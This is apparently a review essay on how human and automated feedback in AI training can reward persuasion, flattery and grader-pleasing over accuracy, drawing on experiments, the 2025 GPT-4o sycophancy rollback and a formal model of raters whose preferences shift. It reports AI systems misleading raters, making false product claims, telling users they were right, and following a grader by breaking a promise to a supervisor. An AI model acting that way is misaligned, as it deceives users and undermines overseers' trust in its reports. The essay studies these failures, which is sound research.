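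Chandna and colleagues reply that the judges in the earlier experiments had other sources of information. One reader of the exchange objected that the paper had presented its setup as standard practice and that later papers had cited it as a natural case of misalignment.

The reply is a fair defense of studying poorly informed scorers, since real raters are often poorly informed, but a weaker defense of calling the setup standard. A person with the passage and three minutes can search it for a suspicious quotation, while a reward model without the passage can't check any quotation. The reply also does little to justify shortening the text for the model being trained, because raters' lack of time doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should be poorly informed too.

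Wen and colleagues offered one piece of evidence that unintended misleading differs from the deliberate kind. A detector that reads a model's internal activations identified bad programs almost perfectly in a model built to write them on a secret cue, but did little better than chance on their own trained model. The two kinds of misleading may work differently inside a model. It could also be that the detector had nothing to find because the trained model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong.

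The measurements on people still stand. Raters accepted many more wrong answers and wrong programs from the trained models, even though they had the passage available or could run the code. But the study can no longer show that ordinary RLHF causes this increase, let alone one of about 20 points. Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible, especially for future models, and accept that training on feedback from users, as opposed to annotators, has already produced misleading behavior in deployed systems.

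### Why persuasion wins when the truth can't be learned

Suppose a scorer accepts 70 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones when the model argues for them plainly. Persuasive arguments raise these figures to 80 and 60 percent. The approval rate then depends on both accuracy and style:

| | Plain arguments | Persuasive arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Half the answers are correct | 55% | 70% |
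| 90 percent of the answers are correct | 67% | 78% |

Training can raise approval by making a model's answers more accurate or more persuasive. A model that never gets the relevant part of the story can't become more accurate, because it can't guess better than chance. If the scorer lacks the story, greater accuracy isn't rewarded, because the scorer accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. Either problem is enough to prevent training from improving accuracy, and the reading experiment had both, so the model could only learn to be more persuasive.

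When both sides have the story, training rewards accuracy, but it still rewards persuasion too. In the example, persuasive arguments add 15 points of approval when half the answers are correct and 11 points when 90 percent are. How much the model improves at each will depend on which is easier to learn, and a capable model with the full passage may find reading comprehension fairly easy. On a task that is hard for the model and hard for the rater to check, the balance would be closer to that in the original experiment. The result is therefore still relevant despite the faults in the code, because they accidentally created an extreme version of a situation that could arise without them.

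### When the system knows and the rater doesn't

In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, described earlier, the chatbot had access to the product information and the buyer didn't. The experiments therefore test what happens when only the scorer doesn't know the truth.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what a chatbot claimed about the cheapest of three products. The chatbot's information showed that the product had the feature the buyer wanted, showed that it didn't, or did neither. Before training, a version based on Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 percent of cases where the information showed that it didn't. After training for immediate user satisfaction, it did so in 67.9 percent. When the information showed neither, the share rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. To estimate what the model "believed", the researchers asked it multiple-choice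 questions and measured the probabilities it assigned to the answers. These suggested that the model hadn't become much more confused about the facts, even though its claims matched them less often.

The rise was somewhat larger when the chatbot didn't know the answer (64 points) than when it knew the answer was no (56 points), which fits the idea that missing information favors persuasion. But the difference is small compared with the overall effect, so the buyer's ignorance seems to have mattered much more than the chatbot's in this experiment. Even a system that has the correct answer can learn to say something else if the person scoring it can't tell.

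The other shopping study, by Liang and colleagues, also tested trained chatbots with real people, comparing the one trained on immediate ratings with one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants rated the two almost equally on the spot, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5, but users of the first chatbot made worse purchases. On a scale where a product that fails the buyer's requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0 and the cheapest suitable product scores 1, they averaged −0.16, while users of the second averaged 0.43. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 percent for the first chatbot and 23 percent for the second. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with how well the purchase turned out only for the second chatbot.

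This is probably the best evidence from real people that a system trained on first impressions can mislead them, and the objection about shortened stories doesn't apply to it. But the chatbot learned from simulated approval, and the human test covered only ten shopping scenarios, with replies written in advance. The test also had no group using the original, untrained chatbot, so it can't show that training on immediate ratings left people worse off than no such training. The simulations suggest that it did, since simulated buyers did steadily worse as training went on. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution is also much less likely to earn a good rating when the buyer can look it up.

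### Learning what the grader wants

Trial and error is enough to explain the results of all these experiments, because training strengthened whatever scored well. A system with beliefs about its scorer could also adapt to a new scorer's preferences without any trials. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for something like this in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI collaborated on the work with Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior.

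It is hard to tell from ordinary behavior whether a model does what its developers want or what its grader rewards, because the two usually coincide. The researchers therefore made them conflict, in these steps:

1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might favor single quotation marks in code while users favor double ones.
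2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and compared how often each used single quotation marks.

The copies should differ in the grader's direction if the model follows the grader, and in the opposite direction if it follows the users. The study measures the gap in log-odds, where a rate p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), so that differences between rates near 0 or 100 percent aren't compressed.

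Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a single o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later stages followed the grader more, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these alternatives against each other instead, the gap changed comparatively little during training. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

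They also tried a preference with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. If the documents had swapped those two preferences, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

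The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed a model trained to please users as leaning slightly toward the grader. The researchers attributed this to that particular model, which had leaned toward the grader at the start. Even if the method is somewhat biased toward finding that models follow the grader, a constant bias wouldn't explain why the gap grew as training continued.

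These results bear less on human raters than the numbers might suggest. The "grader" in the documents is an automated process that scores code, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. Following a grader's preference for certain quotation marks doesn't fool anyone. The broken promise did mislead a supervisor, but that supervisor wasn't giving the score, so it is a different kind of deception from the one in the reading experiment.

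The study does make it more plausible that a model scored by human raters could act on general knowledge of what they reward. It might read that annotators have three minutes and seldom check quotations, and change its answers accordingly before any rater had rewarded it for a false one. To test this directly with the same method, researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that raters check every quotation and another on documents saying that they never do, then count the invented quotations in each copy's answers.

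## Raters who prefer agreement to accuracy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. Sycophancy also need not involve a factual claim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone tells a chatbot that they think they did something wrong, and it answers that they did what was right for them. The answer contradicts the user but gives them the reassurance they hoped for.

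### Three explanations for one high rating

Suppose a chatbot tells a writer that a weak short story is ready to submit, and the writer clicks thumbs-up. The writer may believe the praise and regret the click after repeated rejections, in which case the answer fooled them. Or they may know the praise is generous and enjoy it anyway. The click then reflects what they like, and is a problem only if the developer treats it as a judgment of the story's quality. The praise may also change the writer by lowering their standard for a finished story, so that they give honest criticism of the next one a thumbs-down. More than one of these can be true of the same click.

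Further evidence could separate these explanations. An expert's marked-up copy of the story should lower the rating if the praise fooled the writer, but not if the writer has a taste for praise. A writer with that taste, asked to rate pleasantness and accuracy separately, should give high marks only for pleasantness. To detect a change in the rater, researchers need answers that the rater scores both before and after the conversation. They also need a comparison group that talked with a system that didn't flatter, because people's scores change for other reasons too. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues came close to the test for fooling, and its ratings fell once buyers learned about the products. The experiments on sycophancy each supply some of the other evidence.

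### Higher ratings and firmer convictions

Cheng and colleagues first reported two experiments, with 1,604 people, on advice about personal conflicts. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

Two of the experiments used written scenarios adapted from four posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had sided against the poster each time, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and casual or machine-like. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though a model had written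 all the replies.

In the remaining experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's actions as justified in one group and unjustified in the other.

The table gives the estimated effect of an agreeing reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Scenarios, style varied | Scenarios, source varied | Live chat |
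|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to come back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the two original experiments, participants rated the agreeing replies 9 percent higher in quality and trusted the model's ability and integrity 6 to 9 percent more. In the live chat, participants who received agreeing replies were about 25 percent more certain that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply and 50 percent after an agreeing one.

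The agreeing model seems to have fooled many participants into taking its agreement for an independent opinion, since they called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. It also seems to have changed them as raters, because people who are surer of being right would probably give a critical reply a lower score. But nobody rated a second reply, so the study didn't test this. The researchers also collected ratings and beliefs together, after the conversation, so participants may have rated the reply highly because it had convinced them or simply because they liked it.

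The comparison with disapproval is a bigger problem for the results on certainty. People who are told they behaved badly may lose confidence, so flattery may not explain the whole gap. The researchers had no neutral group because, when they tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been right. The model took its assigned side regardless, so some participants who marked down a disapproving reply were right to do so because the criticism was unfair. The scenarios can at least be judged against the forum's verdict, although that is only a moral opinion.

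### A taste for feeling understood

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral comparison. They gave versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone and style and varied only how each responded to the user's views. Because the model tends to agree by default, they used a second pass to remove remaining validation from the neutral version's replies.

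In one of their studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the agreeing or the neutral version, then rated the different kinds of support it gave. The agreeing version scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for understanding and care, and 0.73 higher for making people feel valued. The difference for practical advice and new perspectives was 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. In another study, 500 people had short conversations with agreeing, neutral and challenging versions, without labels and in random order. Of these people, 54.6 percent said they would most want to continue with the agreeing one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

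This is good evidence of a real preference for agreement. When the questions were separate, raters reported liking the agreeing version for a reason other than the quality of its advice. A single question about "quality", like the one Cheng and colleagues asked, may mix the two. The preference doesn't rule out mistakes, though, because people who chose the agreeing version could have been wrong to think its advice was as useful as others thought theirs was.

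The evidence that agreement makes people more certain is weaker when the agreeing version is compared with a neutral one. After a single conversation, people rated the agreeing version higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next. But in a three-week study by the same team, users of the agreeing version felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging version, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. So part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found probably comes from disapproval making people doubt themselves.

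### When the score fails and opinions hardly move

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no added instructions. They told the objective persona to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to reconsider. They told the soft-sycophantic persona to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona never to contradict the user.

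To measure accuracy, they had a simulated user repeatedly push for wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On a general knowledge test without such pressure, all four personas scored between 53 and 55 percent, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave in but barely affected its knowledge.

Two hundred human participants then each discussed three policy questions with one persona: whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They rated the conversations on five-point scales, and reported their opinion and their confidence in it before and after.

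| | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respect, compared with objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Discussions in which the opinion rating changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions in which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

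A developer who chose a persona by average satisfaction would pick the baseline and rank the most accurate persona last. Yet people changed their opinions about equally often in every group. If the agreeable personas had got their ratings by changing people's views, opinions should have changed more in those groups. The study therefore shows that ratings can favor a less accurate system even when that system is no more likely than the others to change anyone's opinion.

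The conversations had different effects despite the equal frequency. Compared with the baseline, the objective persona moved people about a third of a point toward disagreeing with the policy statement. It also lowered their confidence more often, although the overall test for differences in confidence narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The clearest sign of change came from this persona, which was the most accurate and gave people more reasons to doubt their views.

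The study doesn't show whether the agreeable personas fooled anyone. The accuracy figures come from factual questions and the ratings from policy questions with no agreed answer, so participants never had to choose between a pleasing wrong answer and an unwelcome correct one. Naveed and Fain also varied tone along with agreement. They instructed the objective persona to be direct and skip unnecessary praise, and the sycophantic ones to be warm, so the objective persona's low ratings may partly be a reaction to its tone.

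Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time on a benchmark where 50 percent would be neutral. In a second study, 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one persona. A model that graded the final emails without knowing the persona rated them about equally good in every group.

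### How often training data reward agreement

Raters' preference for agreement affects training only if it appears in the comparisons developers train on. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, a set of choices by paid workers, the workers preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

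Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, where agreeing is correct. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the gap on invalid claims about morals or relationships reached 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters type their own prompts, and people whose own behavior is in question have more reason than paid annotators to welcome approval. That would explain the difference, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions. The gaps are only correlations, so the more agreeable answers may have won for other reasons.

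Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even data that reward agreement for good reasons can teach a model to favor agreement in general. They also found sources of sycophancy that involve no human ratings, so a sycophantic chatbot doesn't prove that its raters wanted flattery. When they trained a small model with an automated judge, grading instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness produced 3 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played those values down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user before the question added 7 points.

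### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI partly blamed user feedback for the ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025. The update, a new version of its main model GPT-4o, flattered people, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it wanted. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

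The update combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and newer data. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse.

New weights could make the reward favor flattery without any change in the raters. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70 percent of the reward and user approval for the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.62. If the main signal counts for only 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.68.

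The user test before release was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured only approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. No release test measured sycophancy. The expert testers who had doubts did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI didn't report in either statement whether users believed the flattery or merely enjoyed it, so it's unclear whether they were fooled. But people in the small trial already liked the model, which suggests that the score failed before raters had much time to change.

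OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user tests look good. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company later also scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying ones. If a similar grader produced both the reward and the test scores, the improvement on the fixed set may be overstated, because the model had been trained to score well with that kind of grader.

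OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers the related problem of users in distress. It reports that an October 2025 update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026), it still scored higher for sycophancy than the company's other models. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers emotional reliance, which the company tests with simulated users, but gives no separate score for sycophancy.

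### Are users entitled to a kind answer?

One objection is that users can legitimately want a kind tone. Someone who asks for comfort after a breakup and rates a comforting answer highly has not misjudged anything, and a developer who discounts that rating is substituting its own taste for the user's. Many people clearly value a model's manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how even users without AI-related delusions can form strong bonds with a model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI argued that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of personalities.

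Kindness and agreement differ, and the experiments mostly show a preference for agreement. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same verdict in a warm or a machine-like style, the style did not significantly change how people rated the reply's quality, how strongly they believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues gave every version the same instructions on tone, and most people still chose the one that agreed with them. A developer can therefore keep the kind tone and drop the unwarranted agreement. This may be harder in training than in an experiment, because earlier work that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

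Some people want agreement for its own sake, and they are entitled to it if they know that is what they are getting. But the participants who called an agreeing model objective apparently did not know. Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. A high rating for an agreeable answer is therefore better evidence that the rater enjoyed it than that it is accurate.

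A response that the user enjoys can also harm someone else. In the experiments on personal conflicts, users were less likely to apologize to the other person after the chatbot had taken the user's side, and the other person could not rate the chatbot's response.

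## What counts as changing a rater

A rater has changed if they would now give the same output a different score. Both the rater and the output must be the same in the comparison. If dissatisfied users stop using a chatbot, its average rating goes up even though nobody has changed their mind. If a user rates this month's answers higher than last month's, the answers may be better.

### Splitting a rise in score

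Write S(x, θ) for the score that a rater gives output x, where θ stands for everything about the rater that affects the score: beliefs about the task, tastes, trust, standards. At first the rater is in state θ₀ and sees an old output, x₀. Later the rater is in state θ₁ and sees a new output, x₁. Write Q(x) for true quality on the same scale. The rise in score, S(x₁, θ₁) − S(x₀, θ₀), is then the sum of three parts:

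- Better outputs: Q(x₁) − Q(x₀).
- Better exploitation of fixed errors: E(x₁) − E(x₀), where E(x) = S(x, θ₀) − Q(x) is the original rater's error about x.
- A shift in the rater: S(x₁, θ₁) − S(x₁, θ₀).

Suppose a chatbot's users rate its answers 6.0 out of 10 at launch and 8.0 after six months of updates. The developer shows the new answers to similar people who have never used the chatbot, and they rate them 7.2. The 0.8-point gap between the two groups comes from a change in the users, and the other 1.2 points of the increase come from changes in the answers. If experts with no time limit find that true quality rose by 0.5, the remaining 0.7 comes from answers that better exploit errors the users were already making.

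Two tests follow from the split. An unchanged rater can judge the new outputs, or the exposed rater can judge an old output again. Suppose the users now give the launch answers 5.6, down from 6.0. They have become harsher about the old answers and more generous about the new ones, as people might after getting used to a new style. Measured on old answers, the shift in the users is −0.4, and the difference between old and new answers accounts for 2.4 points. Measured on new answers, the shift is +0.8 and the difference accounts for 1.2. Both breakdowns add up to 2.0, but they differ because the users' shift depends on which answers they are rating. A developer who ran only one test would miss this. If the users had become more lenient about all answers by the same amount, both tests would have given the same figure.

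Neither test is easy to run well. In the first, nobody can restore a person to how they were six months ago, so the "unchanged rater" is usually someone else, and the comparison works only if the newcomers resemble the users as they once were. A reward model trained on the early ratings can also stand in, since it won't have changed, but it may mispredict how the early raters would have scored answers unlike any they saw. In the second test, people may remember their first score and repeat it. Both tests also pick up drift from any cause, such as a news story about chatbots, so measuring influence, the drift that the system caused, again requires a comparison group.

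The split also assumes that Q stays fixed, which is reasonable for arithmetic. But if the score is supposed to record what the rater enjoys, there is no quality apart from the rater's taste, and when that taste changes, somebody has to decide whether the earlier or the later taste is the standard.

### A model of a person whose judgment moves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned that decision into a formal problem. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts in steps. It has states of the world, available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The reward function is normally fixed. In their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, it depends on the person's "cognitive state" θ:

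- R_θ(s, a, s′) is how a person in state θ scores action a when it takes the world from s to s′.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to world state s′ and leaves the person in state θ′.

One action can change both the world and the person who scores it, and that person can score the same event differently than they would have before.

Saying that a system influenced someone requires a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use inaction. The person's *natural evolution* is the set of paths θ could take, with the probability of each, if the system always did nothing. A policy (a way of acting) *influences* the person if it changes those paths or their probabilities. An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that maximizes it influences the person.

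This definition is deliberately broad. A system rewarded for acting at random might unsettle people even if its reward didn't depend on their reactions, and that would still count as changing them. But "doing nothing" can be hard to define, since a news feed, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The experiments on sycophancy had the same difficulty finding a neutral comparison.

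What belongs in θ is also debatable. Someone who has just eaten breakfast will reject an offer of breakfast, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change in what the person wants. They are also inclined to treat changed beliefs about the world separately, but they note that current methods for learning what people want can't distinguish between hunger, beliefs and preferences. For scoring AI outputs, a changed belief about the task has to count as a change in the rater because it carries over to the next output, while a full stomach can count as part of the circumstances.

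The central difficulty in the model is *normative ambiguity*. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every version of the person that could come about. When one policy is best according to all of them, it hardly matters which version does the scoring, but in an ambiguous situation someone has to choose the version.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example, a system can at each step push conspiracy content at a man called Bob or do nothing. A push makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at +10 and a push at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores a push at +100 and doing nothing at −100. In each state, his scores apply to everything the system does, including what it does while he is in the other state.

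Three steps produce these totals:

| | Each step scored by Bob as he then is | Every step scored by natural Bob | Every step scored by converted Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always push | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| Never push | 30 | 30 | −300 |

Scoring each step by the person as they are at the time favors pushing once the objective counts three or more steps, even though the method sounds fair. A developer does roughly this when adding up a user's clicks or thumbs-ups as they come in. Over H steps, always pushing earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and never pushing earns 10H. With one step, that is −100 against 10, and with two steps, 0 against 20. From three steps on, pushing earns more, and over ten steps it earns 800 against 100. The system is penalized once for natural Bob's displeasure, then rewarded for converted Bob's approval at every later step, so the advantage of pushing grows with the number of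 steps counted.

When Bob gives his later scores, he may know exactly what he is watching and want more of it. If he isn't mistaken about the content, better information about each output, the natural remedy for fooling, may not help.

A less dramatic example in the same paper is closer to a rater who becomes more lenient. In the starting state, the person scores inaction at 5 and an influencing action at 0. In the influenced state, they score the same two options at 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction in both states. But over two steps, influencing them once and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25, while doing nothing twice earns 5 + 5, so the system gains by making the person more generous.

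The running total makes sense only if a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, and nothing in the ratings establishes that. Someone could defend the total by saying that the numbers must be wrong, because if natural Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score the first push at −10,000, and the push would no longer raise the total over any ordinary horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could raise his own numbers in the same way, and each would keep raising them to outweigh the other's, without end. This seems right, and the same problem applies to ordinary star ratings. It is an assumption that a user's four stars in March express as much approval as the same user's four stars in September.

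### Why the original rater is no cure

If the original person scores everything, a system gains nothing by winning over their later self, but it may hold them to what they first wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The approach works for Bob if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep pushing conspiracy content. If he lapsed by chance into his natural state, the system would push him back, against his wishes at that moment. Asking him again every few months may not help, because while he remains a conspiracy theorist he will still say he wants the content. A more ordinary example they give is a therapy chatbot trained on what a user wants at the outset. If the user begins by endorsing an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot will encourage it, even if he would have come to question it by himself.

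Another imagined example of lock-in is a cooking game in which a robot and a person make soup together. The person starts out caring only about the score and delivering plates, but comes to enjoy whatever they do. Carrying one onion to the pot would raise the score, but it would also make the person like handling onions. The robot is scored by the person's original tastes, so it has an incentive to keep the person from ever putting an onion in the pot, because someone who enjoys handling onions will deliver fewer plates.

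Scoring a system by a person's original preferences doesn't guarantee that the system will leave the person unchanged. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. The policy that scores best by his original ambition is to urge him into poetry and keep urging him, even though the changed Derek would rate every day from then on at −10.

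A related problem arises when a system infers what a person wants from what the person does. The thought experiment *Heroin model* considers a system that assumes people act rationally on fixed wants. Under that assumption, any behavior fits some set of wants, though it may be a complicated one, so the system treats whatever the person does after it has acted on them as evidence of what they wanted all along. It treats those wants as a historical fact that it can't affect. To anyone who knows the assumption is wrong, the system behaves as if it were manipulating the person into being easier to satisfy. Better predictions of the person's behavior make this worse, because the wrong assumption is never tested.

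### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the two already described. Most of them closely resemble objectives in earlier work, but Carroll and colleagues proposed the constrained and unanimous ones themselves.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | It pays to convert Bob, given three steps or more |
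| Final reward | The person as they are at the end, for every step | It pays to convert Bob even with a single step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Early mistakes become permanent, and Derek becomes a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives no credit for improving on that path, and Derek still becomes a poet |
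| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only policies that leave their natural evolution unchanged are allowed | It rules out teaching and therapy, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Clickbait pays at once, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version may still turn the person into another |
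| Unanimous improvement (ParetoUD) | Every version; each must do at least as well as under inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Unanimous improvement works when the versions disagree about what is best but agree about what is worst. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but both prefer either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage one of them. Such agreement is rare in the paper's other examples. Across five worked cases, the constrained objective led to inaction in all five and unanimous improvement in four.

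All five cases are toy problems. They prove that each objective can fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would. The model also assumes the designer has perfect knowledge of every version of the person and of what turns one version into another. Carroll and colleagues argue, reasonably, that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because more data about people would not remove the need to choose.

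For ordinary RLHF, the final-reward row matters most. An annotator scores a response after reading all of it, so the score comes from the annotator as they are after any influence the response has had. Carroll and colleagues compare standard language model training to this objective, although they grant that the comparison stretches the idea of a changing preference. It also assumes that annotators return to the same starting state before each new response. If they do, nothing carries over to the next item, and a response that talks an annotator into a wrong verdict has fooled them without changing them. If some of the effect remains, the response has also changed the annotator who gives the later scores.

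Carroll and colleagues think that even a cleverer formula could not avoid all these failures, because a second story has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and on her couch, and a digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energized Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for days when she is tired. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the feed should leave Bob alone. But any rule that uses only the scores and the transitions has to treat the two cases alike, because the numbers leave out what separates them, such as whether the push works by deceiving the person.

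### Four routes to the same score

Both tests from the split measure how much a rater has changed, but not how the change happened. For example, a rater who used to give high marks to medical answers with many caveats could have come to prefer answers without them in several ways.

A rater might come to mark down answers with caveats through learning, persuasion, habituation or manipulation. In learning, she compares fifty answers with the patients' records, finds that the caveats gave nobody useful information, and bases her new scores on what she has checked. In persuasion, a chatbot argues to her that caveats are padding, and she agrees. The argument may be good or bad, but she can see it and answer it. Habituation needs no argument. After she has read two thousand answers without caveats, one that has them looks odd, and she marks it down without being able to say why. In manipulation,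 each answer without caveats might also compliment her on being decisive, so that she comes to prefer such answers without noticing the effect of the compliments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in a similar way. Manipulation means influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest argument, so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. The report adds that researchers disagree about how to apply this distinction in practice.

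One disagreement is over whether manipulation requires intention. People who manipulate others usually mean to, but training can favor compliments because they raise scores, even if nobody planned it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses manipulation that a system's designers never intended, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses how to judge influence that no human intended. For scoring outputs, it seems best to define manipulation by how the influence works on the rater, because the compliments distort her scores by the same amount whether or not anyone meant them to.

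The four routes mix in practice. A good argument can both persuade and teach, and people get used to ideas they have also thought about. Habituation and learning are especially hard to separate, because much expertise consists of reactions that the expert can't fully explain. A radiologist who "just sees" that a scan looks wrong has picked up a habit, but unlike the caveat rater's habit, it has been corrected many times by patients' later diagnoses.

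### A proof, a critic and a lowered bar

Suppose a mathematician is about to mark an answer wrong, reads the attached proof, and marks it right. She has changed her mind about the answer, but that is part of judging and doesn't make her a different rater. Now suppose the proof taught her a new trick, and she would now accept a correct answer she rejected last week that uses the same trick. She has changed as a rater, and asking her to rate the old answer again would show it. The change also removes an error, but a developer who compared only her average scores before and after might mistake it for growing leniency. An answer key can distinguish the two, because learning should make her accept more correct answers but not more wrong ones.

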